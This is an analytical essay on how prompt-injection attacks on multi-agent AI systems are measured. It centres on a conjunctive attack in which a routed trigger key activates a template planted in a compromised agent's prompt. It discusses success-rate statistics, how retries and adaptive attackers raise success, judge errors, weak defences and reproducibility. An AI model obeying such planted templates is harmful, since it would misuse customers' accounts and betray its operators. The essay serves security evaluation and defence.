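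In Arif and colleagues' figures, optimisation widened the gap between the lowest and highest success rates across topologies from 20–30 points to 60–70 points. They write that it narrowed the gap, because the lowest rate rose. The optimised attack is more successful in its worst topology, but the choice of topology matters more than before.

### What fifty episodes can establish

A success rate of 60% from 50 independent episodes has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If none of the 50 episodes succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, because an attack that works 6% of the time fails in all 50 episodes roughly one time in twenty. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes.

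Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the main results. Gemma-2B's mean rose by 37 points, with an interval of about 28 to 46 points. The differences between topologies are also too large to be noise. If all three had a true rate of 60%, the lowest and highest measurements would typically be about 12 points apart, but they were 60 points apart.

These intervals may be too narrow because the episodes may not be independent. With greedy decoding, the same prompt should give the same output, and each episode draws its agents from only 20 role descriptions. In the extreme case, the key always arrives and whether the template activates depends only on the compromised agent's role. The 50 episodes would then contain only about 18 distinct cases, and the interval around 60% would run from about 38% to 79%. Narrowing it would require more role descriptions, since running more episodes with the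 same 20 would hardly help.

### Testing the model on three routing biases

The estimates of about 0.30 for the account affinity α and 0.73 for P_template on GPT-5-mini came from the success rates at a routing bias ρ of 0 and 0.8. A stricter test estimates both from the rates at 0 and 0.4, then compares the predicted rate at 0.8 with the measured one. Arif and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it needs only their figures and the routing formula.

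For GPT-5-mini, raising ρ from 0 to 0.4 added 29 percentage points to the success rate, so P_template is 0.29/0.4 = 0.725, and α is 0.22/0.725, or about 0.30.

| | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| P_template, from the first two rates | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| α, from the first two rates | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| α + ρ at a ρ of 0.8 | 1.07, clipped to 1 | 1.10, clipped to 1 |
| Predicted success rate at a ρ of 0.8 | 70% | 73% |
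| Measured success rate at a ρ of 0.8 | 69% | 73% |
| Prediction without clipping | 75% | 80% |

The predictions are within about a point of the measurements. The two estimates of α are also close, as they should be if both models sat behind the same simulated router. So routing seems to have been certain at a ρ of 0.8, and the remaining failures came from the template.

However, the agreement is closer than the data can support. If each rate came from 150 episodes, the unclipped prediction of 80% for GPT-5-mini would have a standard error of about 9 points. The measured 73% wouldn't rule out that prediction, so the main reason to believe in the clipping is that the formula includes it.

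The number of episodes is uncertain. With 50 episodes, every rate must be a multiple of 2%, but five of the six published rates for these models are odd (19%, 47%, 51%, 69% and 73%). These rates must come from a different number of episodes or from averages over several configurations, such as 50 episodes in each of the three topologies. If they are averages over topologies, the estimated α is also an average and may not describe any single topology.

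If the estimates are right, making the router slightly less sensitive to the key will not reduce the success rate at first. Lowering ρ from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves arrival certain and the success rate at 73%.

### Why a correlation of 0.995 proves little

Arif and colleagues can't calculate gradients through the deployed models, so they optimise a surrogate formula in place of the real success rate. To check the formula, they measured how often the key arrived and how often the template activated once it had, for each of nine combinations of topology and ρ. The product of these two rates had a correlation of 0.995 with the measured success rate.

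The product should exactly match the success rate for any attack or system, as long as all three rates come from the same episodes and the predicate counts only activations after arrival. In the example with 200 episodes, (140/200) × (98/140) equals 98/200 because the 140 cancels.

The published products do not exactly match the measured success rates. The product averaged 53% in the star, 47% in the chain and 52% in the DAG, while the measured rate averaged 50%, 52% and 57%. These gaps could arise if the experimenters used different episodes for the product and the measured rate, or averaged each factor over the three models before multiplying.

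The correlation is also hard to reproduce. For each topology, the paper gives the minimum, mean and maximum over the three values of ρ, so the middle value can be calculated. The resulting nine pairs have a correlation of about 0.96, which is too far below the reported 0.995 for rounding to explain. The summary and the correlation may be based on different data.

More seriously, the check didn't test the formula used in the optimisation. That formula leaves out α, so it gives a success rate of zero when ρ is 0. The lowest products in the check, presumably for ρ = 0, were 13% to 16%, and the lowest measured rates were 15% to 20%. The formula also implies that doubling ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the success rate, but the rate for GPT-5-mini rose by less than half.

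Correlation doesn't detect errors like these, because it ignores constant offsets and differences in scale. For GPT-5-mini, the correlation between ρ and the measured success rate is 0.997 across the three settings, even though a formula proportional to ρ is off by 22 points at the first setting. The average absolute error would be a better measure of fit.

A real test would estimate the two factors without using the success rate. The tester could measure α and ρ by sending segments through the router alone, and P_template by giving key-bearing segments directly to the compromised agent. The product would then predict the success rate of the whole system, and that prediction could be wrong, for instance if the client agent rewrote the segments on the way.

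### What another attempt is worth

An attacker who fails can usually try again. How much this helps depends on which random draws are repeated. Take a P_route of 0.3 and a P_template of 0.7, so that a single attempt succeeds 21% of the time. Ten attempts then succeed with these probabilities:

| What each new attempt redraws | Example | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rule-based router, greedy decoding | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |
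| The agent's output | Rule-based router, random sampling of outputs | 0.3 × (1 − 0.3¹⁰) = 30% |
| The route | Random router, greedy decoding | 0.7 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 68% |
| Both | Random router, random sampling of outputs | 1 − 0.79¹⁰ = 91% |

In the first row, the attack works every time in 21% of cases and never in the rest. In the last row, each attempt has a 21% chance of success in every case. A test with one attempt per case can't distinguish the two situations, but retrying would help an attacker only in the last row.

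The simulated system of Arif and colleagues resembles the third row, since its router draws at random and its agents use greedy decoding. With the values estimated for GPT-5-mini, an attacker whose key had no influence on routing would succeed within ten attempts in 0.73 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or 71%, of cases. This is close to the 73% for a single attempt when ρ is 0.8. Routing bias therefore matters much less to an attacker who can make the same request ten times unnoticed, provided the router redraws each time.

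Control runs need the same number of attempts as the attack. GPT-5-mini printed the marker in 5% of key-only episodes at a ρ of 0.8. If attempts were independent, ten key-only attempts would produce at least one false activation about 40% of the time. Comparing ten attempts with both halves present to a single key-only attempt would therefore make the attack look more dependent on having both halves than it is.

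Cases also differ in how vulnerable they are. Chouldechova and colleagues, who criticised comparing one response per prompt with the best of 392, repeated part of the underlying experiment on two Llama 2 models. They drew 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose much more with temperature.

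For example, one set of 100 prompts might contain 20 that always succeed and 80 that never do, while in another set every prompt succeeds 20% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, both sets have an expected success rate of 20%. If a prompt counts as successful when at least one of 49 independent attempts works, the first set stays at 20% and the second reaches nearly 100%. Higher temperatures moved the Llama 2 models towards the second pattern by giving some prompts that had always failed a small chance of success.

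Repeating a plain harmful prompt can work nearly as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised harmful prompts to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, their judge counted at least one response as a successful jailbreak. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point difference means little, but the method's advantage over repeated plain prompts is much smaller than its advantage over a single plain prompt would be.

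If the attacker has several keys, the number of attempts isn't enough to define the success rate. Suppose one key works on half of the requests and another works on the other half. The best single key succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who can try both on every request always succeeds.

Other factors stay the same no matter how often the attacker tries. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) studies agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools. An attacker who chose the best wording for each type of scenario could succeed in at most 75% of the scenarios. An attacker who put the instruction in every tool output also reached 75%. Combining the two strategies would not have raised this limit, because every wording failed at every position in five scenarios, though an untested attack might still succeed in them.

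### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some developers of large models now report prompt injection results by number of attempts in their system cards. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta published results for its Llama models but none for repeated attempts.

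The most detailed figures therefore come from Anthropic, which has an interest in their being favorable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Opus 5. The last column below shows the rate we would expect, given the single-attempt rate, if every attempt were independent and every case equally vulnerable.

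| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, and the difference is largest after many attempts. One would expect this if some cases were much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.5, the figures fit a model in which attacks never succeed in 37% of cases and succeed 7.5% of the time on each attempt in the rest. This model predicts a 34% success rate after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. Other mixtures would also fit, and the 37% might include cases that need thousands of attempts.

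The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the models. The card does compare models on the benchmark used for Opus 5, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in that card.

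The injection success rate also depends on the surface, so no single rate could describe Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface with safeguards, its rate was still 57.1% after 200 attempts, while in a restricted coding environment none of 200 attempts succeeded.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios that matter, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2.3%. But the scenarios were designed, not sampled, so this limit doesn't cover attacks the designers didn't think of.

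Attackers who learn from each failure can do better than independent attempts would suggest. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 browser tasks, starting with a ready-made injection and allowing up to 64 adaptive attempts in total. The results for four of the agents were:

| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 adaptive attempts | Prediction for 64 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
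| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

Sonnet 5 was the most vulnerable of these four models to a single attempt but the least vulnerable to an adaptive attacker. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 had almost the same single-attempt rate, but their rates under adaptive attack were 30 points apart. The single-attempt rate is therefore too low, and it is also a bad guide to which model is safer. The published rates for the conjunctive attack cover only fixed keys and templates, so it is not known how much an adaptive attacker would gain.

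### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations treat the score of each episode as correct. If a judge recognises a true success with probability t and wrongly reports a failure as a success with probability f, the expected success rate is

ASR = t·π + f·(1 − π).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

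The difference comes from the kind of mistake the judge makes. In 100 responses from each system, 50 are true successes. For the first system, the judge recognises 38 of these and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, for a total of 46. For the second, it recognises 45 and wrongly counts 15 failures, for a total of 60. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both systems.

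If testers know t and f for each system, they can correct the rate:

π = (ASR − f) / (t − f).

For the two systems, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), which both equal 0.5. To estimate t and f, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for every system and every attack method. The correction becomes unstable when t and f are close, because it then divides by a small number.

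Changing the judge can even change which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe responses as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe system will appear to fail at least once in 100 attempts 87% of the time. A tester who reports whether an attack succeeds at least once in many attempts should confirm each apparent success by a second method, or the reported rate may consist mostly of judging errors.

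The exact search for the marker in the conjunctive attack avoids most of these errors.

### The defence results

The two controls that Arif and colleagues tested on GPT-5-mini at a ρ of 0.8 lowered the measured success rate but barely changed false activation:

| Control | Success rate | False activation (sum of two regimes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 8% |
| Approved list of tools | 62% | 7% |
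| Only the text each agent needs | 58% | 7% |

Arif and colleagues don't state how many episodes these rates represent. The approved list lowered the success rate by 11 points. With about 50 episodes per row, the interval for that change would run from a 7-point increase to a 29-point reduction. The interval for the restriction on text would run from a 3-point increase to a 33-point reduction, so neither control would have a clear effect. With 150 episodes per row, both intervals would just exclude zero.

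A new experiment would need about 280 episodes per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 73% to 62%. It would need more than 2,000 to tell whether the second control is better than the first. Using the same requests and routing draws in every condition would reduce these numbers, because some of the random variation would cancel.

The reductions are also small compared with what an attacker gains from another attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the second control would succeed at least once in two tries 82% of the time, compared with 73% for one try without any control.

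Arif and colleagues write that the attack still works under "full-stack controls", but they report no result for the two controls together. If each control removed the same share of attacks as it did alone, about 49% would remain.

Since an agent needs no tool to print the marker, it is not obvious why an approved list of tools should affect the success rate at all. There are several possible explanations besides chance:

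- The injected template might lead the agent to call a tool before printing the marker, and a rejected call might make it stop or change its answer.
- The control might add instructions about permitted tools to the agent's prompt, and the extra text might weaken the template's influence.
- The software might end an episode after a rejected call, before the agent has a chance to print anything.

If the first explanation is right, the control interrupts the attack, although a template that didn't use tools would get around it. If the second is right, enforcement doesn't matter, and any extra text of similar length might work as well. If the third is right, the drop is partly due to how the test software handles errors. A tester could distinguish these explanations by logging every tool call and adding a condition in which the agent sees the list but nothing enforces it. If the success rate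 falls to 62% in that condition too, the text is responsible.

It isn't clear what else the restriction on text removes in a star topology, where each remote agent already receives only its own segment. It may sometimes strip out the key as unnecessary, which would lower the probability that the key arrives. If it removes other text instead, it can only work by changing how the agent responds. Counts of how often the key arrived would distinguish these two cases.

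Testing only at a ρ of 0.8 may hide the benefit of a control that acts on routing. If α is about 0.30, the key would still always arrive after a control lowered ρ from 0.8 to 0.7. At a ρ of 0.4, the same 0.1 reduction would lower the success rate from 51% to about 44%.

The results for guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, are similarly puzzling. Arif and colleagues tested PromptGuard and four versions of Llama Guard, and reported detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The scores fell sharply after optimisation, almost to zero for the smaller guards. But the optimisation changes only the positions of the key and template and the simulated router's bias, so a guard that is given the user's request receives the same key as before, perhaps in a different segment. F1 scores alone can't show whether the guards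 missed more attacks or raised more false alarms.

The marker may also make the controls look weaker than they would be against harmful actions. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 81% of tasks, while those that had to change something in the application succeeded in 29%. Printing a marker is closer to changing an answer. An approved list of tools might rarely stop the agent from printing a string but still block most unauthorised changes to a customer's account.

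## What has to be published for others to repeat the test

Only someone who repeats the experiment of Arif and colleagues can find out why a list of approved tools weakens an attack that needs no tools. Repeating an experiment can mean three things:

- In a rerun, another team executes the original code on the original models and checks that it produces the published numbers.
- In a rebuild, the team writes its own code from the published description and checks that the results are similar.
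- In a transfer test, the team takes the conclusion to a different system, such as a travel assistant with a commercial router, and checks whether it still holds.

A rerun needs the code, the exact prompts, the model versions and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers that make a program repeat its random draws. It doesn't need a written threat model, because the code has to contain a value for the account affinity α whether or not anyone reports it. So a rerun can succeed even if the paper describes a different experiment from the one in the code.

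To rebuild the test, another team needs every part of the threat model that affects the result: who sets each quantity, the routing distribution and its values, the topology rule, how the agent's prompt is assembled, and the activation predicate. The original random seeds are of little use because new code will use them differently, so the two teams can expect only statistical agreement. If each runs 50 episodes of an attack with a true success rate of 60%, their measured rates could differ by 19 percentage points by chance. To agree within 5 points 95% of the time, each would need about 740 episodes.

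A transfer test needs the activation condition, the control regimes and a success criterion that applies to the new system. The old values of α and the routing bias ρ are specific to the old router, so the team has to measure them again. The 73% success rate on GPT-5-mini probably won't carry over, but the attack might still need both the key and the template.

Nguyen and colleagues used INFUSE, their benchmark for agents that type commands, to test whether attacks still work in a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. They took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded, and changed only the harness. In the new harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, 22.4% of the attacks succeeded again, ranging from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

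The change of harness may not explain all of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues selected attacks that had worked once, and some of these might have failed on a second try even in the original harness. GPT-4o-mini also completed only 14% to 21% of the users' tasks in the new harnesses, so some attacks may have failed because the agent struggled with tasks in general.

### What 72 security papers left out

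*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined how often research on language models and security leaves out what a reader needs to interpret it. The review covered all 72 papers centred on LLMs that the team found at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test data that may have been in the model's training data, or inputs too long for the model to read in full.

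Every paper had at least one pitfall. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers judged to be present, partly present or likely. The reviewers' agreement was moderate (an average score of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the figures for individual pitfalls are approximate.

Three of the pitfalls matter most for repeating an attack on agents:

- Prompt sensitivity means that a small change in wording can greatly change a model's output. A result from one fixed prompt may therefore not hold for another prompt or another model. The reviewers found this problem, at least in part or as a likelihood, in 23 papers.
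- The surrogate fallacy is to draw conclusions about models that nobody tested, often larger ones, from results on the models that somebody did test. It affected 34 papers.
- Model ambiguity means that a paper doesn't identify the exact model. It affected 62 papers wholly or in part, and none of them discussed it.

### Which model was it?

A company may offer several dated versions of a model, called snapshots, under one name. To see how much this ambiguity matters, Evertz and colleagues gave several snapshots a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the January 2024 one, so a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. The two GPT-4 snapshots differed much less, at 9.6% and 8.1%,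 and that difference could be due to chance.

Snapshots also matter when a model acts as a judge. In an experiment on hate speech, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 recognised 82% of hateful posts, while a preview version from January 2024 recognised 41%. If a model judging attacks changed that much, the measured attack success rate could halve without any change in the system under test.

Open models vary in another way. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that they take up less memory. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test at several levels of quantisation, using versions from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. These are some of the success rates:

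| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues observe that more heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable. That fits CodeLlama from Ollama, but Llama 2 from the same source was least vulnerable at 2 bits. The two 8-bit versions of CodeLlama differ by 49 points, so the source can matter as much as the number of bits. A reader who knows only a model's name and precision may therefore still test the wrong model.

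The conjunctive paper has this problem too. Arif and colleagues list Gemma-2B but cite the technical report for Gemma 2, a later generation that also includes a model with about 2 billion parameters. "Mistral-7B" and "LLaMA3-8B" also fit more than one release, and the paper gives no date for GPT-5-mini. According to the ethics statement, the experiments used open-source models and no proprietary services, but the appendix includes results for GPT-5-mini.

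The precision of the open models is also unknown. Arif and colleagues ran their experiments on several graphics cards of roughly the GTX 1080 Ti class, which has 11 gigabytes of memory. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, so they must have split the model across cards, kept part of it in ordinary memory or quantised it. The results of Evertz and colleagues suggest that quantisation could change the success rate considerably.

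### A specification sheet

A specification sheet would make such gaps easy to spot. The one below lists what is needed to rebuild an attack on several agents and compares that list with the text of the conjunctive paper. Arif and colleagues also released code, which may supply some of the missing entries.

| Field | What to publish | Conjunctive paper |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter sorting | Who sets each quantity, and its permitted values | Stated, with conflicting accounts of who sets ρ |
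| Routing distribution | The formula, every value in it, and the rule that classifies segments | Formula and hand-set values of ρ stated; α and the rule for account segments missing |
| Topology rule | The number of agents, and who passes what to whom | Star stated; chain and DAG only described in general terms; number of agents missing |
| Requests | The set of user queries, and how the client splits them | One example with three segments; query set missing |
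| Prompt construction | The text of each part, and the order of the parts | Order stated; fixed headers left to the code; key and template withheld |
| Activation predicate | The exact test, and the output it applies to | Exact match for a marker stated, in two versions |
| Regimes | The attack components present in each control condition | All four stated |
| Models and decoding | Snapshot or file version, precision, decoding method, maximum output length | Names and greedy decoding stated; the rest missing |
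| Episodes | The number for each configuration and regime, and what varies between them | 50 per configuration, with roles from a pool of 20; unclear for the larger models and the defences |
| Seeds | A seed for each source of randomness | Missing |
| Log | Each routing decision, final prompt and output | Routing decisions, the compromised agent's outputs and activation results recorded |

The paper is better than many on prompt construction and regimes because Arif and colleagues define them with formulas. For example, the formula for "wrap", one of the template's three positions, puts the template between a fixed header and the user's segment. Two teams would therefore build the same prompt, even though a reader might assume from the name that the template surrounds the segment.

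Arif and colleagues describe their routing model as "concrete, and reproducible", but they don't publish α, which has a large effect on the success rate when the key doesn't influence routing. In that case ρ is 0, and the success probability is α times P_template. With the P_template of 0.73 inferred for GPT-5-mini, a team that guessed an α of 0.1 would get a success rate of 7%, and one that guessed 0.6 would get 44%. The published rate is 22%. At a ρ of 0.8, the guess hardly matters, because any α of at least 0.2 makes arrival certain.

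The rule for recognising account segments is just as important. Arif and colleagues say such a segment might contain "account-lookup semantics", which leaves many cases undecided. For example, a request to pay for a flight with reward points could count as an account segment or a flight segment. If a rebuilt system missed one account segment in five, those segments would never reach the compromised agent, and the success rate at a ρ of 0.8 would fall from 73% to 58%. Arif and colleagues measured the same drop with the better of their two defences.

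Without the code, others can only guess how to rebuild the chains and DAGs, because the paper omits the number of agents and the rules for passing segments along.

Some symbols also have two meanings. In the routing formula, α is the account affinity, but in the appendix it also labels the variables that the optimisation procedure adjusts to place the key. The symbol aᵢ is the agent that receives segment i in one place and the segment's account affinity in another. The optimiser's estimate of P_route multiplies this affinity by ρ, while the routing formula adds α and ρ. A reader who took the two affinities to be the same quantity would calculate a delivery probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for a key when the routing formula gives 0.7.

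The description of the optimisation contains other errors that a team would have to resolve. The algorithm cites a numbered equation for its loss, the quantity it minimises, but that equation defines the template-only regime. One term in the loss also grows with P_template, so minimising the loss discourages effective templates, although the text describes the term as encouraging them. These problems mainly affect the optimised results, so a rebuild should probably begin with the experiments in which Arif and colleagues set ρ by hand.

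Arif and colleagues link to their code in their paper, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026. A team repeating the work should search the code for the value of α, the test for account segments, the chain and DAG rules, the query set and the seeds. The repository can change, so the team should also record the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. If the code differs from the paper, a rerun has to follow the code, and the team should report the difference because readers of the paper will have a different experiment in mind.

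### Logs that others can score again

Nguyen and colleagues record much more of each run in INFUSE. Every run starts in a fresh Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The container's image fixes the starting conditions, and the container limits network access and computing resources. When the agent finishes, the software freezes the container so that automatic checks can inspect the files as the agent left them.

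During the run, the software writes an execution trace, a structured log of every action the agent takes and every piece of text it receives. Each entry has one of 15 types. Twelve are for things the agent encounters, such as a configuration file or an error message, and three are for things it writes. The trace also marks the objects that the attacker altered. Nguyen and colleagues label each record with the model, task, attack, seed and defence, so a reader can find the run behind any result.

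Such traces let other researchers change the success criterion without rerunning the agents. Nguyen and colleagues used them to test their own judge, GPT-4o-mini. Human annotators read a sample of 219 traces, deliberately chosen to include many difficult cases, and identified 60 successful attacks. The judge missed 24 of them. A majority vote of three judges from different companies scored 0.92 for agreement with the annotators beyond chance, compared with 0.53 for the single judge. Without the traces, nobody could have measured the judge's errors, and they would have stayed in the published rates.

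Scoring by a language model is also hard to repeat exactly. When GPT-4o-mini scored 388 traces a second time, it gave only 90.2% of them the same label.

Storage is not a serious obstacle to publishing the logs. An earlier release of INFUSE, with more than 39,000 runs, is about 12 gigabytes as raw logs and 37 megabytes in a compressed format. If the conjunctive paper ran 50 episodes per configuration in each regime, its main experiments on the three small models total about 7,200 episodes, so their logs would probably be smaller.

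INFUSE doesn't identify the exact version of most of the closed models it tested. Nguyen and colleagues list file versions for all seven open models, but give dates for only two of the 12 closed ones. They label nine as the latest version, and give no date for GPT-4o-mini, which is also the judge. The provider withdrew Claude 3 Haiku before they could run it without attacks. They set the temperature to 0, but point out that fixed settings and seeds don't guarantee identical outputs from a company's servers.

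An agent system with a router needs a few more log entries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose recording where outside content sits in the final prompt, because models tend to give more weight to text near the end. Their proposal is for deployed applications, but the same entry would confirm the template's position in a conjunctive attack. For each segment, the log should also include the agent chosen and the routing probabilities, which would let a reader recover α directly instead of inferring it from success rates.

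### Withheld keys and templates

Full disclosure conflicts with preventing misuse. Arif and colleagues say they anonymised sensitive trigger keys and template contents in the paper and the code, and their published example uses placeholders. If the experiments used other text, running the released code with the placeholders would be a different experiment. A team that got a lower success rate couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or the placeholders were less effective.

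Withholding the text makes some results harder to repeat than others. The simulated router checks only whether the key is present, so a team can repeat the routing measurements with any harmless string. But P_template depends on how a model responds to the particular key and template, and the guard model tests also depend on the text, since a guard might detect one template and miss another. Without the text, readers also cannot check that each half looks harmless on its own, which is the property that makes the attack worth studying.

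The benefit of withholding a template is harder to judge. A template that only makes an agent print a marker does no damage, but someone could replace the marker with a harmful instruction. However, an attacker who can edit a supplier's prompt can probably write a template without help. The case for withholding is stronger for a template that works unchanged on many products than for one that works in a single simulated system.

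Nguyen and colleagues released the templates for all 56 of their attack scenarios under an open licence, while acknowledging that others could adapt them for misuse. During the tests, they kept the agents in isolated containers and redirected any stolen data to a harmless destination. They note that the release consists of fixed texts and doesn't include a model trained to generate new attacks.

Researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing placeholders. They could release one working key and template whose only effect is the marker, and give more dangerous versions to other researchers on request. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld text, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Someone who later received the text privately could use the hash to confirm it was the original. Researchers would need to add random characters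 to a short key before hashing it, because otherwise an attacker could guess keys until one matched.

With a table of one row per episode, anyone could check the doubtful template-only rates for the optimised attacks and see whether the two defences reduced arrival or activation. Each row would need only the model, topology, regime, ρ, seed, the agent that received each segment, and whether the key arrived and the marker appeared, so the table would reveal no attack text.

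## What realism costs and what simplification hides

Even a complete log records only what happened in the system the experimenters built. Arif and colleagues simplified theirs by using an abstract router, a single compromised agent, a fixed template, independently routed segments, mostly small models and simulated privileges. Each choice makes the experiment easier to run or interpret but could also change the success rate.

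### Six simplifications

The abstract router reduces routing to two numbers, the account affinity α and the routing bias ρ. The experimenters could therefore change ρ alone, which would be hard to do with a commercial router. But they could not learn whether a harmless-looking key ever produces a ρ of 0.8. If several suppliers offer interchangeable account agents, the key would probably produce a smaller bias in a real router, and the 73% success rate on GPT-5-mini would fall. If only one agent handles accounts, the key reaches it nearly every time even without bias, so the 22% success rate measured at a ρ of 0 would rise to about 73%.

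With a single compromised agent, the experimenters know which output to search for the marker. But a supplier that runs several agents may give them all the same prompt, so one edit would compromise them all. If a router chooses evenly among four account agents regardless of the key, the key reaches a compromised agent 25% of the time when the supplier runs one of the four and 50% when it runs two. Allowing a second compromised agent would therefore raise the success rate, but it would also roughly double false activations, making the attack easier to notice.

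The template and key also stay the same however often they fail. Every episode then tests the same attack, so the average has a clear meaning, but it leaves out whatever an attacker could gain by adapting. Letting the attacker adapt would almost certainly raise the success rate, particularly against a defence. Fixed attacks can also make defences look stronger than they are. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked agent runs, reports that Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced attack success to zero on four public benchmarks with a simple filter and concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening. Other researchers found that a defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks by ignoring every instruction from a third party, although most such instructions are benign and helpful.

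Assuming that segments are independent reduces P_route to a one-line formula, but real agents often share a conversation history or act on what another agent has just found. Existing benchmarks mostly leave this out too. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the agent's next action in these benchmarks typically depends only on the user's first prompt, not on anything it reads along the way. Linking the segments would probably raise the attack's success rate in a system that retries failed tasks or shows every agent the whole history, because the key would reach more agents. It would lower the rate in a system that summarises the text between steps and drops the key.

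The behaviour of larger models is harder to predict. Small open models are inexpensive to run and don't change from year to year, but they may be easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested 80 pairs of user and injected tasks and found that attacks optimised on smaller open models did not transfer to frontier models like GPT-5. Those attacks were indirect injections, hidden in untrusted outside data. The conjunctive template sits in the agent's own prompt, which the model is supposed to obey, so a model that follows its operator more faithfully might activate more often. The larger models that Arif and colleagues tried showed no obvious resistance. At a ρ of 0.8, attack success rates on these models were slightly above the small models' averages after optimisation, though the small models used learned values of ρ.

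Simulated privileges keep the experiment safe because the agent only prints a marker. They also remove every obstacle between agreeing to misuse an account and doing it, such as a permission check in the database or a request for the customer's confirmation. Real privileges would probably lower the success rate, perhaps by a lot. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded just over a third as often when they had to change something in the application instead of only an answer. A similar drop would reduce the conjunctive attack's success rate from 73% to about 26%, but the attacks are too different for this to be more than a rough guide.

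Removing all six simplifications could therefore raise or lower the success rate, so the measured rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a real attacker would achieve. In research on image classifiers, the simplified attacker is weaker than a real one. The conjunctive attacker is stronger than a real one in some respects, because the experimenter chooses how strongly the simulated router responds to the key, and weaker in others, because the attack never adapts.

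### A class of vulnerability

Arif and colleagues answer some of this by calling their routing model "intentionally abstract". They present the results as evidence of a structural class of vulnerability that may occur in many systems, and they don't claim a rate for any deployed router. This defence is reasonable because showing that a vulnerability can occur takes much less evidence than showing how often it does.

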